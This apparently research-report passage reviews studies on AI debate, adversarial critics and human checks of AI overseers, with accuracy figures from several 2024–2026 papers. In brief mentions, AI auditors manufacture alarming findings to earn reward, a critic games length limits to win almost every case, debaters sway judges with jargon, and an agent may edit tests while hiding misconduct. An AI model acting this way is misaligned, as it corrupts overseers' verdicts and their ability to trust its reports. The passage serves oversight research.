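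The argument applies most to overseers trained with rewards. Rosu and Wang found that auditors rewarded for concerning results manufactured alarming findings. Rewarding an opponent for valid innocent explanations could motivate it to expose such findings. The argument is weaker for models that only follow a prompt, because no reward depends on the verdict.

Advocates also have reasons to hide evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models two opposed advocates who each own some of the evidence, and the decision is an average of what they disclose. Each discloses only items on its own side of the eventual decision. Giving both overseers access to the whole record would help, because one could find what the other withheld.

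Experiments on AI debate suggest that hearing both sides helps some judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested judges that depended on advocates for evidence from a text. Judges were right 68% of the time with one advocate, 72% when they assessed two opposing advocates separately and compared the results, and 75% when they read both together. These advocates did not rebut each other, so the improvement came from having evidence for both sides.

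More recent results depend heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from a single advocate did not raise it. Among AI judges without a planted prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

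A critic that knows no more than the judge may add little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic assessed another model's answers to programming and logic problems. This improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, so a developer may not need to include rebuttals.

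Opposing roles were less useful when the evidence was already complete. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a program reached a verdict only when the auditor accepted a quotation. The system was right on 164 of 300 claims, a single judge on 186, and a vote of five readings by that judge on 196. Using the single judge's verdict whenever the system reached none gave 195 correct answers, at about the same cost as the vote.

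The more persuasive side is not always right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate training kept a weak judge accurate for longer. But in early trials without word limits, the critic learned to write at such length that it won almost every case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave both sides in debates about detective stories equal access to the evidence. Techniques such as jargon and extra length moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical debates may be less affected.

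The judge can reach the wrong verdict even if both sides are honest, because one side's evidence may be easier to find. Suppose an agent edited tests in ten runs, each time for a good reason. The accuser finds all ten edits by searching for the names of the test files. The reasons appear in different words and in different places, so the defender finds only four with the same search budget. The judge sees six unexplained edits and may infer guilt. When misconduct is well hidden, the judge may instead clear a guilty agent, because the defender can easily produce hundreds of honest runs. The judge therefore needs to know what each side searched, and to treat an unexplained edit as a reason to read the whole run.

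### A person who opens the surrounding context

A person who reads the text around an overseer's quotation can discover that an edit that looked suspicious was a legitimate repair. But this checks only how the overseer read the passages it chose, and the person may already believe the overseer's verdict.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They knew that the answers were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those were wrong. In the end they were 73% to 74% accurate, but would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted every answer.

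Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this did not improve their overall accuracy. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Similarly, when an overseer is wrong, the passages it tells a person to check could fail to reveal the mistake. But checking a transcript should be easier than researching an unfamiliar legal question, because the transcript often contains direct evidence of what the agent did.

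The developer can reduce both commitment and selection bias with a blind check like the one in the Broiler Chicken case. The developer mixes the cited runs with randomly drawn ones and withholds the overseer's verdict until the person checking the runs has judged them all.
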